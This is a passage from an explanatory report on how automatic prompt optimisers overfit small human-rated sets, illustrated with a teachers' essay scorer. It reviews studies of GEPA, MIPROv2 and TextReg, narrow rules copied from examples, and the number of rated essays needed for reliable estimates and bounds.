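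They then fixed five hypotheses in a written plan and ran a confirmatory study with eight runs per condition and new held-out items. This time they took the errors shown to the rewriting model from a separate pool, so that the size of the selection set affected only the evaluation.

| Model and task | Held-out gain with 16 / 64 / 256 items | Inflation with 16 / 64 / 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 |
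| 7B, TREC | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 |

When the selection set had 16 items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on held-out items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. This reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings, but not on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

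The other hypotheses had less support. Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce better instructions, and they did on TREC but not on GSM8K. They also expected loops with 16 items to reduce accuracy on Banking77, as they had in the exploratory runs. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points, well within chance, while the selection-set score rose by 12.5. Finally, they expected two stricter rules for accepting a rewrite to improve the final instruction, but neither did.

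In the same runs, instructions accepted in the first round, where the model's assumptions hold, had an average overstatement of 9.1 points with 16 items, close to the predicted 9.0. The prediction was much less accurate in some individual settings, such as Banking77, where the overstatement was 12.9 points and the prediction was 7.0. After the loop had already accepted an instruction, each later acceptance added only 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 expected if the items had been fresh rather than reused. Lock-in would produce this smaller increase, but other explanations are possible.

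Each acceptance added a smaller error, but the errors still accumulated. With 16 items, inflation relative to the seed instruction averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the last ten. Drawing a new selection set every round did not help in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. With three runs and 64 items at a time, the loop accepted twice as many rewrites and ended with a smaller held-out gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3.

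### A good seed prompt, GEPA and MIPROv2

A one-sentence seed leaves plenty of room for real improvement, which keeps overstatement from being the whole story. Hu and Tang therefore restarted the loop from an instruction that an earlier run had already tuned, with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. Over eight runs with 16 selection items, the loop reported an average gain of 14.8 points on TREC while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5. On Banking77 it reported 11.7 points for a real gain of 0.2. With 256 items the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points and the real ones 4.6 and 2.0. (Hu and Tang added four of the eight runs after seeing the first four, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.)

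They also ran the two DSPy optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, with Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks and the larger Qwen3.8-27B proposing instructions. GEPA was allowed the same number of calls to the scoring function for each size of selection set. MIPROv2 chose among about 16 proposed instructions, which were almost the same for both sizes. Each entry in the table gives the result with 16 selection items, then the result with 256, both averaged over five runs.

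| Optimiser, start and task | Reported gain | Held-out gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one-sentence seed, TREC | 45.0 → 17.0 | 18.5 → 19.0 | 26.5 → −1.9 |
| GEPA, one-sentence seed, Banking77 | 22.5 → 4.5 | 3.7 → 0.8 | 18.8 → 3.7 |
| GEPA, tuned start, TREC | 25.0 → 3.0 | 1.6 → 0.8 | 23.4 → 2.2 |
| GEPA, tuned start, Banking77 | 25.0 → 3.7 | 4.1 → 1.9 | 20.9 → 1.7 |
| MIPROv2, one-sentence seed, TREC | 11.2 → 12.1 | 5.8 → 11.4 | 5.5 → 0.7 |
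| MIPROv2, one-sentence seed, Banking77 | 5.0 → 2.5 | −1.6 → 0.1 | 6.6 → 2.4 |

The larger set always reduced the overstatement, though for MIPROv2 on Banking77 the reduction could be chance. It raised held-out gains much less reliably. MIPROv2's gain on TREC doubled, and all five runs improved, but GEPA's gains did not grow. On GSM8K, where the model already solved 95% of the problems, the reported gain from a shorter GEPA run with 16 items was 6.2 points, but the resulting program was 0.9 points worse.

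GEPA's results are flat partly because its budget is fixed. Scoring a candidate on 16 items uses a sixteenth as much of the budget as scoring it on 256, so from the one-sentence seed GEPA collected 91 candidates with the small set and nine with the large one. A search with more candidates is more likely to find a good prompt, but also more likely to pick one that scored well by luck. MIPROv2 tried nearly the same number of candidates with each set. Its results are the better guide to what more ratings would do for the teachers, who are short of human ratings, not machine scores.

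GEPA's larger overstatements were also 1.1 to 1.9 times the size the model predicted. GEPA also uses validation results to help choose which prompts to revise, so luck influences the candidates before the final choice.

### Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite

One way to avoid accepting bad rewrites by luck is to require stronger evidence that they help. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) tested this on small Qwen models, using a second model to rewrite their prompts. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was known to be a large improvement. A rule that kept any rewrite with a better score on 40 reused items found this improvement in most runs, but 30% to 42% of all the changes it accepted brought no gain on fresh items. Shawn's rule, which required stronger evidence, accepted only the real improvement.

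The rule works like a bet with a starting stake of 1. It uses only items on which exactly one of the two prompts is correct. The stake grows by 50% when the new prompt is correct and shrinks by 50% when the old one is. The rule accepts the new prompt if the stake reaches 20, which keeps the chance of accepting a useless rewrite below 5% when the items are fresh.

Thirty essays are too few for this. If two prompts differ on 20% of them, only six essays count, and even six wins in a row would bring the stake only to 11.4, so the teachers would reject every such rewrite, however good. If they used McNemar's test, a standard comparison of two classifiers on the same items, they would accept a new prompt at the usual 5% level only if it won all six.

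Hu and Tang found the same trade-off. They first judged single decisions on fresh sets of 16 items and found that the keep-if-better rule lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision. Stricter rules avoided the loss, mostly because they accepted far fewer rewrites. The best of them accepted a rewrite in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for keep-if-better, but 59% of the rewrites it accepted were harmful, about the same share as under keep-if-better.

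In the confirmatory study, where the loops reused their 16 items, the advantage disappeared. A rule that used an earlier pilot run to estimate how often rewrites help ended 2.1 points below keep-if-better on average (p = 0.06). Another rule, which chose the best candidate on half of the set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half, ended 1.6 points below keep-if-better. Using McNemar's test lost 7.4 points of real gain on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

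Shawn's more favourable results are compatible with these. The planted improvement was worth more than 50 points, which even a strict rule could easily detect. When Shawn reduced it to about 18 points, the strict rule captured 14 of them and keep-if-better captured all 18.

### What 64 fresh items can show

A loop can instead accept rewrites as before and measure the result on items not used for selection, which Hu and Tang call an audit set. They scored the seed and the instruction in use after 19 rounds on 64 such items, then compared the difference in scores with the gain on 300 other items. Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loops' own reports overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, and the audit eliminated this bias.

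A single audit had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 5.7 points, compared with 15.5 for the loops' own reports, but this was still nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points. Sampling alone explains an error of this size. If two prompts differ in correctness on 20% of items, the standard error of the measured gain on 64 items is √(0.20/64), or 5.6 points. The typical error was 10.7 points with 16 audit items and 4.4 with 128. Hu and Tang estimate that resolving gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

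They also tried to correct the reports without new items, by multiplying each accepted instruction's lead by the loop's own estimate of the shrinkage factor. This also nearly removed the average bias, but the typical error was 10.7 points. The correction took away too much on TREC, where the first gains were real, and too little on the other two tasks. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller reporting method that accounts for the selection, but it too needs items that the tuning did not use.

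Hu and Tang say the audit takes little extra computation, since it adds 128 evaluations to a loop that already makes 1,280. The teachers would also need 64 more human ratings, which would triple the number they have.

### From classification to scoring

All of Hu and Tang's tasks were classification or arithmetic, with a fixed correct answer for each item. The reasoning behind the winner's curse applies directly to scoring when the measure is exact agreement, because each score then either matches the human rating or doesn't. The formula depends only on the number of items, the number of candidates, how often the candidates differ in correctness, and how much they differ in quality. The last two may be different for scoring prompts. A small change in a rubric's wording can move many borderline essays from a 3 to a 4, so prompts that are about equally good may differ on a large share of essays,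 which would increase the excess.

The few results from tasks closer to scoring show the same pattern. *SPLICE* (2026) reports a prompt search on SST-5, a task in which a model rates sentences from film reviews on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. The search raised accuracy by 5.9 points on the items used to select the prompt, but by only 0.1 on test items. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a model judged whether sources supported a claim. Two prompts each got 16 of 24 development items right but differed by 8 points on 120 held-out items.

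In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to tune the prompt of an agent that writes reports with citations. Language models graded most aspects of the reports from 0 to 1. The winning prompt raised the score by 0.202 on 24 validation tasks but by only 0.079 on 500 held-out tasks. Nearly half of the prompt was answers copied from the training questions. Those answers cannot explain the gap, because the validation tasks covered other topics and the prompt gained only 0.090 even on the questions whose answers it contained. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selecting the prompt on a small set with a noisy judge.

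A rough calculation partly supports them. GEPA chose from seven prompts, including the seed, and the held-out results imply that gains varied between tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.32. If all seven prompts were equally good, the winner's score on 24 tasks would be about 0.06 too high on average. The seed prompt also scored 0.03 lower on the validation tasks than on the held-out ones. These two effects explain about three-quarters of the overstatement of 0.123. The rest could be due to chance, or to GEPA using validation scores to choose which prompts to revise. The overstatement was 0.160 and 0.034 in two repeat runs, so a single run is weak evidence of its usual size.

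The calculation is harder for QWK because it has no simple per-item variance, but the highest of several noisy values will still be too high on average. Scorers that give different scores on repeated runs add more noise. Hu and Tang's model predicts a larger winner's curse when such noise differs between candidates.

The quality of the seed prompt may matter most. The teachers' seed already contains a rubric that describes each score, so their case is closer to that of the loops that started from a tuned instruction. With 16 selection items, the reported gains from those loops were 12 to 15 points, even though held-out accuracy had barely changed or had fallen.

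## How a prompt comes to describe its examples and not the scoring standard

The winner's curse comes from luck in choosing among prompts. An optimiser can also write details of the rated essays it reads into the prompt. Testing the prompt on newly rated essays would correct a lucky score, but a prompt with a bad rule will keep misgrading essays until someone removes the rule.

### A rule written for one essay

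Suppose essay 17 calls for a ban on phones in school. It claims that most students want a ban, citing a survey of five friends. A teacher gave it a 2, but the scorer gave it a 4 for its clear position and relevant evidence. The optimiser resolves the disagreement by adding a line to the rubric.

Before:

> 5 = clear position, relevant evidence, convincing reply to an objection
>
> 4 = clear position and relevant evidence, but a weak reply or none
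>
> 2 = a position with little support

After:

> 5 = clear position, relevant evidence, convincing reply to an objection
>
> 4 = clear position and relevant evidence, but a weak reply or none
>
> 2 = a position with little support
>
> An essay that relies on a survey of classmates gets at most a 2.

| Essay | Survey | Teacher | Scorer before | Scorer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17, in the set | Five friends | 2 | 4 | 2 |
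| New | Three friends | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| New | 140 students, method explained | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| New | 60 students, no reply to objections | 4 | 4 | 2 |

None of the other 29 essays uses such a survey, so the rule raises in-sample agreement by one essay, or 3.3 points. Suppose that six in every 100 new essays use one, in the proportions the table shows. The rule would then correct two scores and make four wrong, lowering held-out agreement by 2 points. A better rule would be that a few people's answers can't support a claim about most people, which is the teacher's actual objection. It would correct essay 17's score without changing the scores of essays with careful surveys.

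Optimisers can easily miss such a rule. GEPA first tests a revised prompt on the same batch that led to the revision, which favours a rule written for one of its items. A separate selection set can expose the rule only if it contains a well-run survey. Otherwise, the rule doesn't lower the prompt's score and can survive in a prompt selected for other reasons.

### Copied items and examples on one topic

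Lumer and colleagues tuned a research agent, and copied answers came to fill nearly half of the winning prompt. The copying began with the first edit the optimiser accepted. Across the seven candidates, the share of copied text rose with the validation score (a correlation of 0.83), but they do not think the copying caused the improvement. The same series of edits also added useful rules about citations.

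Lumer and colleagues also wrote new questions on the training topics. The tuned prompt raised the score by 0.071 on topics whose answers it contained and by 0.154 on the others, with 48 questions in each group. Some of the answers copied into the prompt did not match the dataset's answers. They conclude that the copied text made the prompt longer without making it better.

Copying ratings into the prompt could raise a scorer's training results more than an answer key could raise the research agent's. The agent's seed prompt already answered 92% of the training questions correctly, while the teachers' seed prompt matches only 60% of their ratings. A prompt that contained the other 40% of the essays with their ratings could match almost every rating in the original set and be no better than the seed prompt on new essays.

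A prompt can copy an example without quoting it. For instance, the rule "an essay that calls uniforms cheap without giving prices deserves a 3" describes one essay, but it would pass a check for shared eight-word sequences like the one Mitra and Mahmud ran.

A scorer can also learn the topic of its worked examples instead of the scoring standard. If all three examples in a prompt argue about phones, the scorer may learn which points a good essay about phones makes. Testing the prompt on new essays about phones will not reveal this. Lumer and colleagues' prompt gained 0.112 on all the new questions about its training topics and 0.079 on unfamiliar topics, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

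### Longer prompts

Most optimisers add rules more easily than they remove them. The research agent runs on two prompts, which together grew from 1,069 words to 3,611 in the winning version. Two further revisions exceeded 4,000 words and scored lower on validation, though 24 tasks are too few to show that the extra length was the cause.

A rule added late may also fail to take effect. Wahi describes an agent that kept trying to open files it had no access to. An instruction to stop, added below an older instruction to read a file first, fixed two of four failing cases. Moving it to the top and stating that it took priority fixed all four.

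However, a prompt's length alone is a poor guide to whether it is overfitted. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) tests a method that sorts a model's errors into types and adds guidance on each type to the prompt. Cutting the guidance to a line or two per type lowered accuracy by about two points on average.

### TextReg and shifted tasks

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, study prompts that become both longer and narrower during tuning. They are concerned with shifted data, meaning items that differ in kind from the tuning items, such as harder versions of the same puzzle. For a prompt p and a shifted collection of items D′, they define the gap

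Δ(p; D′) = L_D′(p) − L_train(p)

where L is the average loss, such as the error rate. Prompt distributional overfitting occurs when tuning lowers the training loss but widens this gap. The widening equals the overstatement defined earlier, with the shifted items as the held-out set. A prompt can therefore overfit by this definition and still improve on the shifted items, as long as it improves more on the training items.

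Their measure of what goes wrong in the text is representational inefficiency:

I(p) = (length in tokens) × (1 − average scope of the rules)

Scope measures, from 0 to 1, how relevant a rule is across the whole range of inputs. In a counting task, an instruction to list every item before counting has a wide scope, while "When the input mentions tomatoes, count them as vegetables, not fruits" has a narrow one. A 200-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 has an inefficiency of 20, and a 400-token prompt with an average scope of 0.5 has an inefficiency of 200.

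Nobody can measure scope directly, so the method, also called TextReg, has a language model judge it in three stages:

1. Before each rewrite, the model sorts the proposed corrections into general rules, patches for a single case, and changes of style. It keeps only the general rules, rewritten without names and numbers. A running list records how often each accepted rule has come up, and a correction that keeps recurring is more likely to count as general.
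2. After the rewrite, a program checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and the model judges whether its rules have become narrower. If either has happened, the model writes instructions to shorten the prompt, broaden its rules, or both.
3. The next rewrite receives these instructions along with the new corrections. Where they conflict, the rewriting model tries to satisfy both with one edit, and the correction takes priority if that is impossible.

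Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five or seven. In one type of puzzle, the task is to find the order of the objects, and in the other, it is to find where an object ends up after a series of swaps. The researchers compared TextReg with TextGrad, an optimiser that revises prompts from written criticism. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four small models.

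| Test puzzles | Untuned prompt | TextGrad | TextGrad, as many model calls as TextReg | TextGrad with a length penalty | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, 5 objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 56.9 |
| Ordering, 7 objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 50.1 | 48.5 | 51.5 |
| Swaps, 5 objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 60.2 | 68.4 |
| Swaps, 7 objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 58.6 | 64.1 |

On held-out puzzles with three objects, TextGrad improved on its starting prompt, from 91.0% to 92.2% for ordering and from 84.5% to 89.8% for swaps. Both prompts would have passed a standard held-out test. Yet on the longer ordering puzzles, TextGrad's prompts did 3 to 5 points worse than an untuned prompt that only asked for step-by-step reasoning.

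TextReg reached 91.5% and 86.0% on the three-object puzzles, slightly behind TextGrad, but was ahead on all the longer ones. Removing its second stage raised accuracy on the three-object puzzles from 88.8% to 90.1% but lowered it on the longer ones.

Some of TextReg's lead comes from other sources. It uses about twice as many model calls as TextGrad, and giving TextGrad the same number cut the lead to between 0.5 and 5.4 points. The test models also differed from the model used for tuning, so the results reflect both a shift in the puzzles and a change of model. When Fu and colleagues both tuned and tested on Llama-3-8B, TextReg's lead on seven-object swaps fell from 10.3 points to 3.2. When they did the same with Phi-3.5-mini, a deficit of 0.6 points became a lead of 1.7.

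Shorter prompts were not enough either. A third optimiser, REVOLVE, produced the shortest prompts, but TextReg's reached higher accuracy. The prompts started at 41 tokens and grew to 351 with TextGrad, 160 with TextReg and 131 with REVOLVE. On the seven-object puzzles with two of the models, accuracy started at 42.0% and ended at 39.8% with TextGrad, 47.0% with TextReg and 43.9% with REVOLVE.

None of these tasks involves matching human ratings, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be for a scorer. The distinction still matters to the teachers, because testing the prompt on a random draw from this year's pile would measure only how well it scores this year's essays. If next term's assignment asks students to review a book, a rubric full of rules about surveys and school policy could pass that test and still score the reviews badly. The teachers would need rated book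 reviews to detect the problem.

### Prompts tuned for a strict or a lenient judge

The source of the feedback can also influence how narrow the rules become. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for models that answer Swiss law exam questions. Two LLM judges, the stricter DeepSeek-V3 and the more lenient Qwen3-32B, scored the answers from 0 to 100. The judges' own scoring prompt did not change.

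In each of six rounds, the answering model reviewed its answers to 60 questions and the judge's criticism, then revised its own prompt. Elganayni and colleagues used another 240 questions to choose which version to keep and 2,541 for the test. They then had each judge score answers produced with prompts tuned for the other judge. The table shows gains over the original prompt on the test questions, in points.

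| Answering model | Tuned for strict judge, scored by strict | Tuned for strict, scored by lenient | Tuned for lenient judge, scored by lenient | Tuned for lenient, scored by strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.40 | 2.31 | 5.45 | 7.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.79 | 1.00 | 4.20 | 3.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.72 | 3.21 | 6.51 | 3.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.97 | 5.77 | 6.74 | 12.06 |

The strict judge mostly criticised answers for including things they should have left out, and the prompts tuned on its feedback filled up with prohibitions and points of law from particular questions. One has several rules about how to treat general partnerships. Another has a rule against straying from one article of the criminal code to two others. The lenient judge more often criticised omissions, and its feedback led to outlines that suit almost any legal question.

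For three of the four models, the prompt tuned for the lenient judge did better than the one tuned for the strict judge, even when the strict judge scored the answers. This fits poorly with Elganayni and colleagues' conclusion that strict feedback makes a prompt overfit to the judge, because a prompt fitted to the strict judge should at least do best with that judge. Overfitting to the 60 tuning questions would explain the result more easily, since rules fitted to those questions would be of little use on new ones, whichever judge scored the answers.

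Even that is a guess. The prompt with the partnership rules had the smallest gains of the four tuned for the strict judge, but the one that names articles of the criminal code had the largest. The study also has only one tuning run per combination, and the judges differ in more than strictness. The lenient judge is also one of the answering models and is closely related to another.

In these results, a higher score means that a judge preferred the new answers, not that a scorer agreed more closely with people. The results give no reason to pick a lenient model as a scorer or to recruit lenient raters. When a scoring prompt is tuned, human ratings take the judge's place, so the nearest equivalent would be to tune a prompt on one strict teacher's ratings and test it on a colleague's. The legal study is a good reason to try this, but it can't predict the result.

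### Limits on edits and examples

Wahi limited how much each round of tuning could change a prompt. A program rejected any revision that changed more than two instructions or added more than one example, though it allowed up to five changes when existing rules needed restructuring. This slows the build-up of narrow rules but doesn't limit the total, so ten rounds that each add one example could still put a third of the teachers' essays into the prompt.

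Examples had to meet further conditions, because copying a case is the quickest way to memorise it. Each example had to replace names and dates with placeholders, recreate the pattern of a case without quoting it, and state the principle before showing a wrong and a right response. A reviewing model also checked for runs of about ten copied words and for names that appeared in only one case.

Wahi reports what these checks stopped, but not whether they improved held-out results. In about 50 rounds, the program rejected two revisions for having too many examples. The reviewing model approved six others that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, so reading a rule is evidently not enough to predict its effect.

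Another approach is to write rules only from errors that recur. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, tuned prompts for models that answer questions about images. At each step, their optimiser pooled up to 30 errors and summarised the common patterns before rewriting the prompt. Its prompts lost less accuracy between validation and test than those of five other methods, and Liu and colleagues credit the pooling. But only their optimiser had access to the images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling.

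### Specific rules that belong to the standard

All of these defences could remove a rule that is narrow and also correct. *FAPO* (2026) reports such rules in a task that sorts software vulnerabilities by their underlying cause. Broad rules about how general a category to choose had lowered accuracy. Rules for particular pairs of easily confused categories, taken from the conventions of a national vulnerability database, raised it from 78.6% to 82.7%. (For another model, added rules hurt, and the best prompt was two lines long.)

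Recurrence is a weak test of whether a rule is correct when the set is small. If the teachers penalise a feature found in 5% of all essays, there is a 55% chance that at most one of the 30 essays in the set has it. An optimiser that kept only recurring rules would therefore usually miss the rule about that feature.

Wahi asks where a rule comes from. A limit on contract length taken from a published policy would still be right if someone replaced every test case, but the same limit might not be if it was inferred because three failing contracts happened to exceed it. The two rules could have identical wording, so a reader couldn't tell from the prompt alone which one it contains.

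The teachers are well placed to test a proposed rule because they set the standard. They can ask each other whether they would apply it to an essay on another topic, and try to think of a good essay that breaks it. The cap on classmate surveys fails this test because a good essay could use a well-run survey. A rule that an essay with no argument of its own gets a 1 probably passes, even if only one of the 30 essays prompted it. It helps to ask the teachers before showing them how much the rule improved agreement.

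### Deleting a clause

A more direct test is to remove a clause, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and see whether held-out agreement changes. In *FAPO*, one phrase specifying which level of category to use accounted for 2.9 points. Lumer and colleagues removed all the copied answers from their winning prompt and ran it on 100 held-out tasks. The shortened prompt scored 0.731, compared with 0.767 for the full prompt and 0.684 for the seed prompt.

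They treat the difference of 0.036 between the last two as consistent with the copied text having no effect. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.021 to 0.096, so the copied text could also have produced the whole gain over the seed. The tests on the training questions and topics are better evidence that the copied answers were useless.

A rule that applies to few essays is even harder to test this way. The survey rule in the illustration changes six scores in 100, for a net loss of two. On 100 held-out essays, the standard error of that difference would be √(0.06/100), or 2.4 points, which is larger than the loss.

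The teachers can get more from the same effort by starting with unrated essays. They could run the prompt on 300 of them with and without the clause, then rate only the essays whose scores change, about 18 in this example, without looking at the machine's scores. Running the same version twice would show how many scores change from noise alone. If they instead delete one clause after another and keep whichever version agrees best with the held-out ratings, they are using those ratings to choose the prompt, and the ratings are no longer an independent test of it.

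## How many scored examples are enough

The number of rated essays the teachers need depends on what they want to know. About 100 are enough to estimate how often one prompt matches their ratings, to within 10 percentage points. Showing that one prompt beats another by five percentage points usually takes several hundred. A guarantee that covers any prompt an optimiser might write takes thousands, and a modest held-out set gives a better answer with fewer essays.

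### The agreement of one prompt

Suppose a prompt matches the teachers on 60% of a held-out set of n essays. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / n)

| Essays | Margin (points) | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 36% to 80% |
| 30 | 18 | 42% to 75% |
| 100 | 10 | 50% to 69% |
| 250 | 6 | 54% to 66% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many essays. With 30 essays, the plausible range for agreement includes the true values for both the teachers' seed prompt and their tuned prompt.

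The usual margin of error is calculated as if the observed percentage were the true one. Wilson's method instead finds which true percentages would make the observed result unsurprising. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson's method or a simple Bayesian interval for sets of fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The usual interval and Wilson's are nearly the same when the observed percentage is 60%, but they differ more near 0% or 100%. If a prompt matched the human ratings on all 15 essays, the usual margin would be zero, while Wilson's interval would run from 80% to 100%.

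Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson's method for right-or-wrong data. Arawjo warns against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the same items, because with fewer than 100 items, its intervals were too narrow in almost every case. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

These intervals assume that the essays are independent. If ten students wrote three essays each, and the scorer's success has a correlation of 0.3 between essays by the same student, the 30 essays give the teachers only as much information as about 19 independent ones.

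The intervals are also valid only if nobody chose the prompt for its result on these essays. In the earlier case, 20 prompts each had a true agreement of 60% and made unrelated mistakes. The best one would match the human ratings on 24 or more of the 30 essays nearly 30% of the time. Wilson's interval for 24 matches starts at 63%, so the best prompt's interval would miss the true 60% nearly 30% of the time instead of 5%.

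### Telling two prompts apart

When two prompts score the same essays, only the essays on which they differ in correctness show which is better. If they differ on a share d of essays and the true gain is g, the number of essays needed is about

n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². It corresponds to a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size g (80% power). With d = 0.20 and g = 0.05, the formula gives about 620 essays.

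| True gain | Differ on 15% of essays | Differ on 20% | Differ on 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,300 | 1,740 | 3,040 |
| 5 points | 460 | 620 | 1,090 |
| 10 points | 110 | 150 | 270 |

Thirty essays are far too few for any of these. Suppose the two prompts differ on 20% of essays and the new prompt is right on all of those, a gain of 20 percentage points. The exact form of McNemar's test would detect that gain only 57% of the time, because it needs at least six such essays and a set of 30 often contains fewer.

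*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) points out that the statistical power of a comparison between two language-processing systems depends on the size of the test set, the size of the gain, and how often the systems differ. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), one change to a video question-answering system raised accuracy by 3.5 points and another by 3.0. The smaller gain was better evidence, even with the same number of questions, because the systems in that comparison differed on fewer of them.

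Testing both prompts on the same essays greatly reduces the number of essays that need rating. If the teachers tested each prompt on its own essays, they would need about 2,940 essays (1,470 per prompt) to tell 60% from 65%, instead of 620. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar reduction on a public ranking of language models, where comparisons on shared questions typically needed less than half as many items.

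Kotawala also describes an easy way to underestimate the number of items needed, which is to take the figure that several common power calculators return for separate samples and multiply it by the textbook adjustment for shared items. The result is half the number required. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, this shortcut gives 515 items, while the correct formula gives 1,028.

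Comparing more prompts further increases the number of essays needed. If the teachers compared each of 20 candidates with the seed prompt and wanted at most a 5% chance of making any false claim, the simplest correction would be to test each candidate at the 0.25% level. Detecting a five-point gain would then take about 1,180 essays.

Running the scorer several times on each essay can help if its scores vary between runs. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), taking ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But repeated runs only average out variation between runs, so a scorer that gives nearly the same scores every time gains little from them. They don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which essays happen to be in the set.

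The teachers can choose sensibly between two prompts with fewer than 620 essays. If the prompts cost the same to use, it is reasonable to pick the one that did better on the held-out essays, even when the difference could be chance. They need 620 essays to claim that tuning improved the scorer by five points.

### Choosing from a list fixed in advance

When the teachers search for the best prompt, they can use statistical theory to limit how much the winning prompt's score could be inflated, if they write down all the candidate prompts before scoring any essays.

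For a single prompt, the chance that its agreement on n essays exceeds its true agreement by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²), a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. With M prompts, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most M times as large. Setting that total equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

With probability 1 − δ, no prompt on the list has true agreement more than ε below its measured agreement. The bound also holds for the winner, however the teachers choose it. The table uses δ = 0.05 and gives ε in percentage points. Its last column counts every possible sequence of 50 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) from a vocabulary of about 50,000.

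| Essays | 1 prompt | 20 prompts | Every 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22 | 32 | 301 |
| 100 | 12 | 17 | 165 |
| 250 | 8 | 11 | 104 |

If the best of 20 listed prompts matched 80% of the 30 essays, the teachers could be confident that it would match at least 48% of new ones. That guarantee is weak, since their seed prompt already matches 55%. The 32-point margin is much larger than the average winner's curse of 11 points because it has to cover bad luck as well as average luck, and because it must hold however similar the prompts are.

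Because the formula uses the logarithm of M, the limit rises slowly as the list of prompts grows. Going from 20 prompts to 400 raises the limit for 30 essays from 32 points to 39. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, combined 80 prompts with seven models and other settings to make 4,480 configurations, then searched these for a judge that picks the better of two chatbot answers. They tested all the configurations on 400 human-rated pairs, the best 1,200 on 1,200 pairs, and the best 400 on 3,548 pairs.

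Salinas and colleagues fixed the list in advance, so the formula applies. It gives a limit of 12 points for 400 pairs and 4 points for 3,548. They still used another 3,000 pairs to test the winners. Their staged design reduced only the number of machine judgements.

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, apply the same formula to choosing among panels of LLM judges. They advise considering only a few panels when there are few ratings to compare them on.

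### Prompts written during the search

An optimiser writes each new prompt after seeing how the earlier ones scored, so with a different 30 essays it would have written different prompts. The formula has to include those prompts too, so counting only the 20 it tried gives too low a number.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that an optimiser writes just one prompt, which lists the opening line of each of the 30 essays with its rating. That prompt could match the human ratings of all 30 essays but only 60% of new ones. This 40-point gap would be nearly twice the 22 points that the formula allows for one prompt.

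Counting every prompt that the optimiser could have written gives a safe limit, but the last column of the table shows that it is too loose to be useful. The limit is 301 points, and two percentages can't differ by more than 100. Bringing it down to 10 points would take about 27,000 rated essays, and more for the teachers' seed prompt, which is longer than the 50 tokens assumed here.

Counting the possible prompts more carefully helps if the optimiser learns very little from the selection set. Suppose it writes prompts using other essays and learns from the selection set only whether each new prompt beat the current one. After 20 such yes-or-no results, it could have written at most about a million different prompts (2²⁰), if all its random choices were fixed beforehand. The limit is then 53 points for 30 essays and 18 for 250. Most optimisers, including GEPA, get more information than this.

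If the optimiser generates all 20 candidate prompts before it has access to the selection set, the ordinary formula applies again because the prompts don't depend on the essays in that set.

### Making unlikely prompts cost more

Counting every 50-token prompt treats a clear scoring instruction and a string of random tokens as equally likely results of tuning. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, drops this assumption. Before seeing the ratings, the user assigns every possible prompt a probability, with a total of at most 1. More probable prompts then get a tighter limit than less probable ones.

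A language model can supply these probabilities, since it estimates how likely each token is to follow the ones before it. Multiplying the estimates gives the probability P(p) of a whole prompt p. One version of the resulting limit is

ε = √[(ln(1/P(p)) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)]

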